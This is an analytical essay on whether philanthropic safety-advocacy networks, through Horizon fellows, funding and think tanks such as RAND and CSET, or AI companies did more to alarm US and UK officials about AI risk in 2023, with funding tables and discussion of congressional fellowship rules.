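# Did safety-advocacy networks, more than AI companies, make officials alarmed about AI?

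## The rival explanation and what it claims

In 2023 senior officials in Washington and London began to treat severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as an urgent problem. Observers disagree about who persuaded them. Some credit the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose chief executives met a president and a prime minister that spring. Others offer a rival explanation, crediting a network of philanthropic funders, fellowships, think tanks and campaign groups, some of which had worked on such risks for years. Neither explanation settles whether the alarm was justified, because a warning can be right or wrong whether or not its source has a commercial interest in it.

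### From ChatGPT to the autumn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the UK government, in a white paper on AI regulation, classed existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) as "high impact but low probability". On 4 May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met senior officials in Washington (White House, 2023), and President Joe Biden told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Fortune, 2023). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed existential risk with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that month, and that in June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. In the same week, governments at the British summit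 agreed that the most advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in the words of a UK government press release. President Trump had revoked Biden's order by the end of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

### Developers and the safety-advocacy network

Developers are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They inform officials directly through briefings, which include meetings, testimony and documents. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a "focusing event" that further concentrated power in large technology companies. They use the political scientist John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, in which policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Kayser-Bril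 (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI companies of answering awkward evidence by flooding public debate with possible future risks, where cigarette companies in the 1950s called for more research. If that is right, officials' alarm is a sign that the companies' lobbying has worked.

The safety-advocacy network consists of the funders, fellowships, think tanks and campaign groups that press governments to act on severe risks from advanced AI. It has no membership list, so its boundaries are a matter of judgement. Part of its money and many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William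 MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were prominent causes. AI became a major focus for one part of the movement, especially "longtermists", who make protecting future generations from catastrophe a high priority. Many adherents also took jobs at AI developers, which complicates much of the rival explanation.

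Open Philanthropy is the funder that figures most in that explanation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and in the announcement it claimed that from 2015 it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That means building up a research field, which is a smaller claim than having alarmed governments.

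Open Philanthropy's money also started the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks as fellows, who work there for a limited term while an outside body pays their salaries. In October 2023 the Politico reporter Bordelon (2023) described more than a dozen such fellows in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and the rival explanation found a wide audience. Within days Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The network's critics in Bordelon's article were mostly researchers and ethics specialists who wanted stricter rules on the harms of existing AI, but by September 2026 the accusers included the Trump administration, which opposes such rules. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new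 AI bogeyman*, reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks places groups with links to effective altruism in a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The influence of safety-advocacy networks overlaps with that of AI companies. On 30 May 2023 a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Bordelon, Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement, so if it alarmed an official, both the advocacy networks and the companies contributed. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by two scholars in Georgetown University's government department, observes more generally that policy leaders have often deferred to an "AI expert community" in which computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers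 overlap.

### Sense of risk, agenda and policy text

Both explanations are meant to account for urgency, which here means an official's judgement that advanced AI poses a severe risk soon enough to require action now. An official can accept that a risk is severe without feeling any urgency about it. The British white paper, for example, described existential risk as high-impact but improbable, and proposed to monitor it.

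People arguing about influence tend to confuse officials' sense of risk, the government's agenda and the text of a policy. These can have different causes, so evidence that a group influenced one is not evidence that it influenced another.

The best evidence of officials' sense of risk is what they tell researchers who ask them, or what they wrote in private notes at the time. Some of this research predates ChatGPT. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) examined how civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and elsewhere perceived threats to humanity as a whole. Public remarks are weaker evidence because speeches have other purposes. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly of possible "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but Ritchie and colleagues observe that policy action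 did not immediately follow.

The agenda is the set of topics on which officials spend their time. AI was clearly high on it in June 2023, when Fortune reported that top White House officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week. The frequency of the meetings doesn't show which risk the officials had in mind, and job losses and disinformation were prominent worries that summer. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) treats the power to set such agendas as a distinct form of power, and finds that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and a "frame of threat" to humanity. That finding fits either explanation, because developers and the network were both describing AI in those terms.

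Officials sign a policy after agencies, lawyers and outside groups have shaped its text, so the text may not show how worried the officials were. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), places "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely and responsibly. That phrase is weak evidence that the drafters feared catastrophe, because it applies to all eight of the order's principles, which also cover competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is stronger evidence, since it covers models that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, or that could evade human control by deception. But one well-placed drafter can supply a definition without the people who sign the document becoming more worried.

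Officials can also worry about AI and barely change the text of policy. Shortly before the British summit, Sunak said that governments should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", but in the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In Washington, Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico, for *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that "maybe we should be scared" but that legislation would need a specific harm to prevent. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, finds the same pattern on a larger scale, with the AI safety movement failing to win lasting influence over American policy even though the Biden administration was initially receptive. That failure is evidence against the network's power over policy,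 but much weaker evidence against the claim that the network made officials anxious in 2023.

### The five premises

Set out as an argument, the rival explanation needs five premises.

1. The network had people close to decisions about AI, in government offices or in the institutions that officials relied on for advice.
2. Those people carried a distinct message about risk.
3. Officials' concern changed because of that message.
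4. The network was not merely a channel for the developers.
5. The network's effect on officials' concern was larger than the developers' effect.

The premise about access is the easiest to check, because grants, job titles and placements leave records. But access alone proves little, since a fellow may spend the year on another subject or hold views unrelated to the funder's.

The network's message was plainly different from concerns about bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that the focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from those issues. The message was much less distinct from that of the AI developers, whose leaders had signed the May statement. Specific proposals might separate the two camps better than general warnings do. The obvious candidate is licensing, a rule that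 companies need government permission to develop the most advanced AI, but the developers disagreed about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The philanthropic side also differed about catastrophic risk. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

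The argument depends mainly on its causal premise. Supporting that premise requires evidence of what an official thought before and after hearing from the network, and some reason to believe that the contact caused the change. A senator who already worried about AI might have taken on a fellow for that reason. Much of the criticism in Bordelon's article is also about the future. Raji spoke of policies that the network's focus was "going to lead" to, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, spoke of what Open Philanthropy could ultimately push Congress to do. Both are informed people whose forecasts deserve attention, but neither was describing officials who had changed their minds.

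Many of the network's critics would reject the premise that it is independent of AI developers. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" through the fellowships. If Stretton is right, the developers exert their influence through the network, and the rival explanation is no longer distinct from the one it was supposed to replace. The best-known account of the network therefore only partly supports the rival explanation. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, brings a similar charge against organisations that warn of AI's harms. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also objects to the movement's closeness to AI companies, but from the standpoint of someone who wants the industry stopped.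 Levine called the suggestion that money explained the network's behaviour "misguided". The premise requires only that the network had its own aims and would have pursued them without the developers' approval, which is compatible with shared friends, staff and even investments.

### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the rival explanation holds that the network also mattered, and it requires only the premises about access, message, cause and independence. The strong version holds that the network mattered more than the developers did, so it also requires comparing their influence.

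The strong version is much harder to prove than the weak one. A handful of well-documented cases in which a fellow or a think tank raised an official's concern would provide most of the evidence needed for the weak version. The strong version also requires equally good evidence about the effect of the developers' briefings, many of which took place in private. Politico claimed in a headline that the network took over Washington, but its article does not estimate what the chief executives' own visits achieved.

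In some cases, it may be impossible to say whether the network or the AI companies did more to alarm an official. If the official took a chief executive's warning seriously only because an adviser from the network confirmed it, both were necessary, and neither did more than the other. If either warning would have been enough on its own, removing only one of them would have changed nothing.

The strong version also has to specify a government and an outcome, because the network could have done more than the developers to shape a definition in an American order but less to bring about a British prime minister's summit. Even where the network had more influence than the developers, that influence could still have been small. Officials also used ChatGPT and read the newspapers, which may have influenced some of them more than anything a developer or a fellow told them.

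## Fellows paid from outside in Congress and federal agencies

The rival explanation's first premise is that the network had people close to decisions about AI. In Washington, the most visible of these people were fellows. Readers can check where fellows worked in 2023, office by office, using press reports and Horizon's own website, but what the fellows did there is much harder to establish.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

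Horizon grew out of a hiring problem at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped to launch. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled that in 2019 CSET kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and few programmes existed to train them. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis, because Zwetsloot did not yet have a nonprofit of his own.

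Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. The fellows then talk to congressional offices, federal departments, think tanks and other possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, while recent graduates earned $70,000. The host supervises the fellow, and they decide together what the fellow works on.

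Under this arrangement a funder has little control over a fellow's daily work, so any influence it has comes through the choice of fellows. Zwetsloot told the interviewer that Horizon teaches no policy positions and turns away donors who want the fellowship to produce specific policies. Both statements could be true and the programme could still have shifted opinion in Congress, if most of the fellows it chose already shared its funder's worries.

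### The rules on outside pay

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows both on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies. That is right for the agencies but appears to be a mistake for Congress, where the rules are different and in one respect stricter.

The Act allows temporary assignments between federal agencies and certain outside employers, including nonprofits that advise, train or do research for governments. Its definition of a federal agency, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, covers the executive branch, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management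 (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, can add "similar agencies" in the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with an agency such as the Library of Congress.

Congress instead admits fellows under its ethics rules. Both chambers forbid private donors to subsidise official work with cash or free labour, but make an exception for educational programmes. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) dates the exception to a 1977 advisory opinion. A House fellowship must chiefly benefit the fellow's education, and the office should not assign duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, other than by adding to the fellow's knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a drug company keeps paying a scientist's salary while she works for the House Science Committee. The committee may accept her if she stays away from legislation that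 would directly benefit the company.

The Senate Ethics Committee's current guidance, *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, bars fellows paid primarily by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. The supervising senator decides whether the fellowship programme is mainly educational.

Whether Horizon's AI fellows satisfied such rules depends on what counts as an interest. A charitable funder would usually pass if only financial stakes count, leaving aside its donors' investments in AI developers. If policy goals also count, a fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy could hardly have worked on AI at all. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight took this broader view, telling Politico that congressional fellows should stay off any issue on which their funder has specific policy interests. That rule would be clear,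 but it would also stop a health foundation from paying for a fellow who works on health.

Offices usually defend fellowships by saying that they lack technical staff and need the help. But the more a fellow does the work of a missing employee, the harder it is to argue that the post is mainly educational, as the educational test requires. The House committee has also warned that a person who offers free services to a member may have "his or her own agenda".

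The Senate had stricter disclosure rules than the House, at least for a time. Under the rule in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a senator who supervises an outside-paid fellow for more than four weeks must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. Only people who normally work less than eight hours a week are exempt. In a 2021 guide, published before Horizon existed, the Senate Ethics Committee told offices to file these reports. In *Congress* (2016), a letter to House members, the Project On Government Oversight and five other groups complained that House offices did not have to disclose who paid their fellows.

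The Senate rule makes it hard to call the Senate placements covert, as Lazzaro's newsletter did, and Horizon also published fellows' biographies on its website. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made the narrower criticism that paying fellows through Horizon hid the connection to Open Philanthropy. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby using a nominally separate foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy experts. A form that names only Horizon would not address his criticism.

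Federal agencies have more paperwork and a narrower conflict-of-interest rule. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an agency certifies the outside organisation and signs a written agreement for up to two years, which may be extended by up to two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. The assigned person must have worked for the outside organisation for at least 90 days and may not take part in matters in which it has a financial interest. OPM also tells agencies not to use assignments to help people change careers or to offer them permanent posts. If Horizon's agency fellows came in under the Act, that advice fits poorly with Horizon's aim of moving technical people into permanent public service.

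### The offices that hosted Horizon fellows

By the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three colleagues for AI legislation: Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that all three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had proposed licensing with Republican Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Current and former Horizon fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks such as RAND. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first cohort.

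Though the programme was new, it had already placed fellows in key offices. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would draft legislation and educate members of Congress on technology. In September 2023 the Senate held a closed AI Insight Forum for senators, researchers and the heads of technology companies, and photographs taken inside show the fellows from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds.

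The offices described the fellows' work in more modest terms. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policy and the fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and mostly supported Young's work on a national commission on biotechnology. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but said the senator made independent decisions and put consumers ahead of industry. Rounds's office did not respond to repeated requests.

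The House Science Committee replied that its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired full-time, had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some AI research provisions.

Offices have an obvious reason to play down the role of staff paid by someone else. Supervision is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a senior aide without technical training may approve a fellow's memo without being able to judge it. Even so, the offices' replies suggest that two of the six fellows in Congress, Young's and the Commerce Committee's, spent most of their time on issues other than AI. The other four worked on AI in important places, but no published memo, draft or recollection from any of their posts shows a legislator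 becoming more worried.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon both denied steering the fellows. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said Horizon's founders began the fellowship while they were consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then the funder "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placement. Levine declined to say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant, because the figure was still changing as fellows and hosts decided whether to extend. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and had fellows with a range of views on existential risk. He did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

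Both organisations said that they did not screen candidates for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests.

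An invitation to people interested in catastrophic risk would tend to attract those who think the subject important, so it is reasonable evidence that the first cohort leaned towards the network's concerns. It does not show that every fellow shared them, because someone who doubts that catastrophe is likely might still apply in order to study the question. The fellows' work was varied. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who audited AI tools for equity or studied technology infrastructure in Africa, and one who helped to run the government's free COVID test and mask programme.

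### Six more fellows, with company money

Seven weeks after the report on Horizon, Politico published a second investigation by the same reporter, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). It described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, had placed in the Senate. About 35 per cent of their funding came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, and included $150,000 from Horizon. Zwetsloot called Horizon's contribution "leftover general funds" and said that Congress urgently needed people who understood AI.

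AAAS has sent scientists to Washington for 50 years, and it placed more than 270 others in Congress and federal agencies in 2023. The federal government, science foundations and nonprofits pay for most of that larger programme. The AI cohort was the idea of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, too late to help with the AI bills already before Congress. Mundie then wrote to ask friends, many of whom ran the companies, for money. AAAS organised the cohort within weeks.

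Mundie said the idea was a personal initiative, and a spokesperson for OpenAI agreed that Mundie had not acted for the company. Julia MacKenzie, the chief program officer at AAAS, said the AI companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where fellows went. Open Philanthropy gave similar assurances about Horizon. Neither set of assurances addresses a funder's influence over which kinds of expertise Congress gets. Without picking any fellows, a funder can still decide that Congress should have more AI specialists and fewer specialists in, say, labour law.

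Stretton also objected to the AAAS cohort, comparing it to banks paying for the Banking Committee's staff. But the cohort's mixed funding may protect it under the Senate's current guidance, because a 35 per cent share from technology companies would not make the money "primarily" theirs. Bordelon notes, though, that some of the other donors also had ties to the industry.

In early September, the law firm Akin listed the six host offices in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) and reported that the fellows had previously worked in universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Two of the hosts, Heinrich and Rounds, already had Horizon fellows. A third programme, TechCongress, had placed fellows working on AI policy in some of the same committees. The table shows the offices that Politico named for these programmes in late 2023.

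| Office | Horizon fellow | AAAS fellow | TechCongress fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Heinrich | AI | AI | – |
| Senator Rounds | AI | AI | – |
| Senator Young | Biosecurity | – | – |
| Senator Blumenthal | AI | – | – |
| House Science Committee | AI | – | AI |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI, later hired full-time | – | AI |
| Senate Banking Committee | – | AI | – |
| Senators Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly | – | AI | – |
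| Senator Thune | – | – | AI |

The overlap makes it difficult to credit either safety networks or AI companies with a change in these offices. If Heinrich had become more alarmed about AI in the winter of 2023, the cause could have been a Horizon fellow, an AAAS fellow partly funded by companies, or his own meetings with chief executives. Funding and careers overlap too, since Horizon helped pay for the AAAS cohort and Blumenthal's Horizon fellow came from OpenAI. A comparison of offices with and without fellows would have to account for all of this.

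The two programmes differ slightly in timing. The AAAS fellows arrived in autumn 2023, months after the White House had called in the chief executives, so they cannot have started the alarm. Horizon's first cohort had just finished its year when Zwetsloot spoke to the Chronicle in November 2023, so at least some of its fellows were in Washington that spring, when officials' concern was growing.

### Why Congress takes outside-paid staff

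Both sides of the argument about Horizon agreed that it was supplying technical expertise Congress lacked. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on complex technologies. Staff budgets have also tightened. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, experienced this shortage as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman. Moore told Bordelon that nobody in Congress could answer technical questions about a bill on sharing cyber intelligence, so Moore asked a big technology company for help and felt deeply uncomfortable about it.

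TechCongress has placed fellows since 2016, nearly 100 by the end of 2023. Its first backer was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but TechCongress later stopped taking corporate money and turned to philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Unlike Horizon, it avoids fellowships on a single technology, and Moore regards applicants who want to work only on AI as a warning sign. About two-thirds of its fellows want to stay in Congress afterwards, but just under a third are able to.

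Moore's story matters to the comparison between the network and the developers because an office without a fellow may telephone a company for help. An outside-paid fellow could therefore reduce the developers' influence even while increasing the network's. Zwetsloot made a similar case for permanent technical staff, saying that government offices needed them partly to avoid "be[ing] overpowered by corporate lobbying". The argument is weaker for a fellow who has just left a developer than for one with no attachment to any.

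Turnover limits what any fellow can do. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that fellows typically leave within a year or two, before their host institution has learned much from them. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office hosted one of the AAAS fellows, called fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting and training experts, but said better funding would reduce the need for fellowships.

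### What aides can do to a legislator's views

A fellow could change what a legislator believes, or only make it easier for the legislator to act on existing beliefs. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mainly do the second, by helping legislators who already agree with them. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has too little time, staff and information to pursue them all. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence or draft text makes progress on one issue easier, so the legislator does more on it without any change of opinion.

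The same logic applies to fellows. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours of policy work to allocate each week and spends ten of them on AI. A full-time AI fellow adds 40 hours that the office can use only on AI. Even if the office moves its own ten hours to other subjects, its work on AI quadruples. The fellow can therefore change the office's agenda without making the senator more worried about AI.

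This theory fits some of the Horizon placements well. Heinrich, for example, helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, before Horizon existed. But Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators know what they want. In early 2023 many legislators had never formed a view about catastrophic risk from AI, so they were easier to persuade than on an old subject such as gun control. Their paper is also mainly a theoretical model, which they defend with earlier research on lobbying, and it does not measure what any particular aide achieved.

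In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (2017), Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan looked for the effects of aides themselves on House members. They linked members across several Congresses by tracking senior staff who moved between House offices. Members who had employed the same senior staff were more alike than would otherwise be expected, both in how they voted and in how effectively they advanced legislation.

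That finding makes it plausible that staff carry habits and ideas from one office to another. It supports the claim about Horizon less strongly, because senior aides have far more authority than a fellow on a one-year term. Similar members may also attract similar staff, an effect that statistical controls can reduce but not rule out. Votes, like policy texts, are also a poor measure of how alarmed officials are.

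Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed congressional chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 2016 for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). They received 101 responses, from about a tenth of the people they approached. They asked the aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported each of five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions, and compared the answers with estimates of local opinion from large surveys. Aides were often far off, usually because they overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Their errors tended to follow their own opinions, and were larger among aides who had more contact with business groups.

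If the people aides meet can influence how they see voters, those people may also influence how they see a new technology. But the link with business groups is a correlation, and aides who already lean towards business may seek out its lobbyists. The same reasoning would also support influence by AI developers at least as much as by the safety network, because developers were meeting congressional staff too. The study concerned aides' views of voters, so it doesn't estimate how often legislators adopt an aide's view of a danger.

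Given this research and the placements, Horizon's fellows are more likely to have increased the amount of work on AI in a few important offices than to have made the senators afraid. They could also have done both, since a senator who receives more memos about AI will read more about its risks, and some of those memos may be alarming.

### Growth since 2023

Horizon is now several times larger than when Politico described it. It had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's January job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon also said that all its fellows had found placements and that a large majority of alumni stayed in policy or public service. By July, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026)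 put the number of fellows and alumni at more than 100. The fellowship is offering its 2027 cohort salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Its past hosts include the White House and what is now the Department of War.

Horizon's funding has also grown. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about two-fifths of the total. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distribute money on behalf of other donors. The filings therefore partly answer the question that Zwetsloot left open in 2023, though they do not settle what share ultimately comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. The Good Ventures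 grant was more than four times Horizon's first-year spending, which suggests that Horizon still depended heavily on its original backers.

Horizon also places fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical report from 2025, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The newspaper's main concern was export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls, and another researched them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay on in government.

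The newspaper also reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow was involved. Many national security conservatives favour such controls for reasons unrelated to existential risk, so the bill is poor evidence that the network's message had an effect. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon replied that only host organisations direct the fellows' work.

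These later placements are little evidence of what alarmed officials in 2023, but they show that offices of both parties still want technical staff paid from outside. AAAS was recruiting another congressional AI cohort for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports that the program placed 15 fellows in its sixteenth cohort to advise on subjects from AI to energy. One joined the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another went to Wyden's office, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

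### Proposals for permanent expertise

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft framework for governing the most advanced AI models. Few congressional offices have anyone who can assess such a text. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said that staff often arrive with no instruction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI". The foundation, a right-of-centre think tank, runs its own AI fellowship for conservatives.

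The most ambitious proposal is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports over 23 years at the request of committee heads. Its board had a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, so committees that distrusted each other could work from the same analysis. A fellow in a single senator's office cannot provide that. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million, and thinks it would need a different design because committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

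Expanding what Congress already has would be cheaper. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team to take over part of the old office's mission. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar considers it better than nothing but not a full replacement for the old office. Congress could also spend more on committee staff, or create an office of specialists in designing regulations.

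Kosar broadly favours privately funded fellowships, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders to supply people it could hire itself. Cost is a small part of the reason, because the whole legislative branch accounts for a tiny share of federal spending. Kosar thinks the larger obstacle is that voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue for more.

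## Think tanks and the drafting of the 2023 executive order

Philanthropists supply officials with technical help through think tanks as well as fellowships. In 2023 one think tank, the RAND Corporation, helped the White House write part of President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND is a nonprofit that has done research for the US government for 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres. Most of its work has nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI, and it is part of the safety-advocacy network because of its president, a few colleagues and one donor. Its help with the order is the best-documented case of the network shaping a policy's text. The evidence that RAND also made officials more worried is much weaker.

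### Open Philanthropy's grants to three think tanks

Open Philanthropy funded three think tanks that advised Washington on AI: RAND, Georgetown's CSET, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specialises in defence policy. The table draws on the grant pages of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, except for the entry on RAND's biosecurity grant, which comes from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

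| Think tank | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme in technology policy; research fund |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity research |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; centre for China studies |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
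| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the centre |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years | General support, especially for work on security and AI |
| CNAS | September 2018 | $400,352 | Outreach on technological risk |
| CNAS | October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million over three years | AI policy and governance |
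| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8.3 million over three years | AI policy and governance |

Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend its grants to RAND. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023), the funder had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security", and Matheny chose to spend the April grant on training and research. He had the same discretion over the October grant. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), he spent part of it on research on China, so not all of the money went to work on AI catastrophe.

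CSET exists because Open Philanthropy funded it. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes CSET's purpose as nonpartisan technical analysis of emerging technologies and security, and names Matheny as its first head. The three grants total $101.9 million, consistent with the more than $100 million CSET announced for 2019 to 2025.

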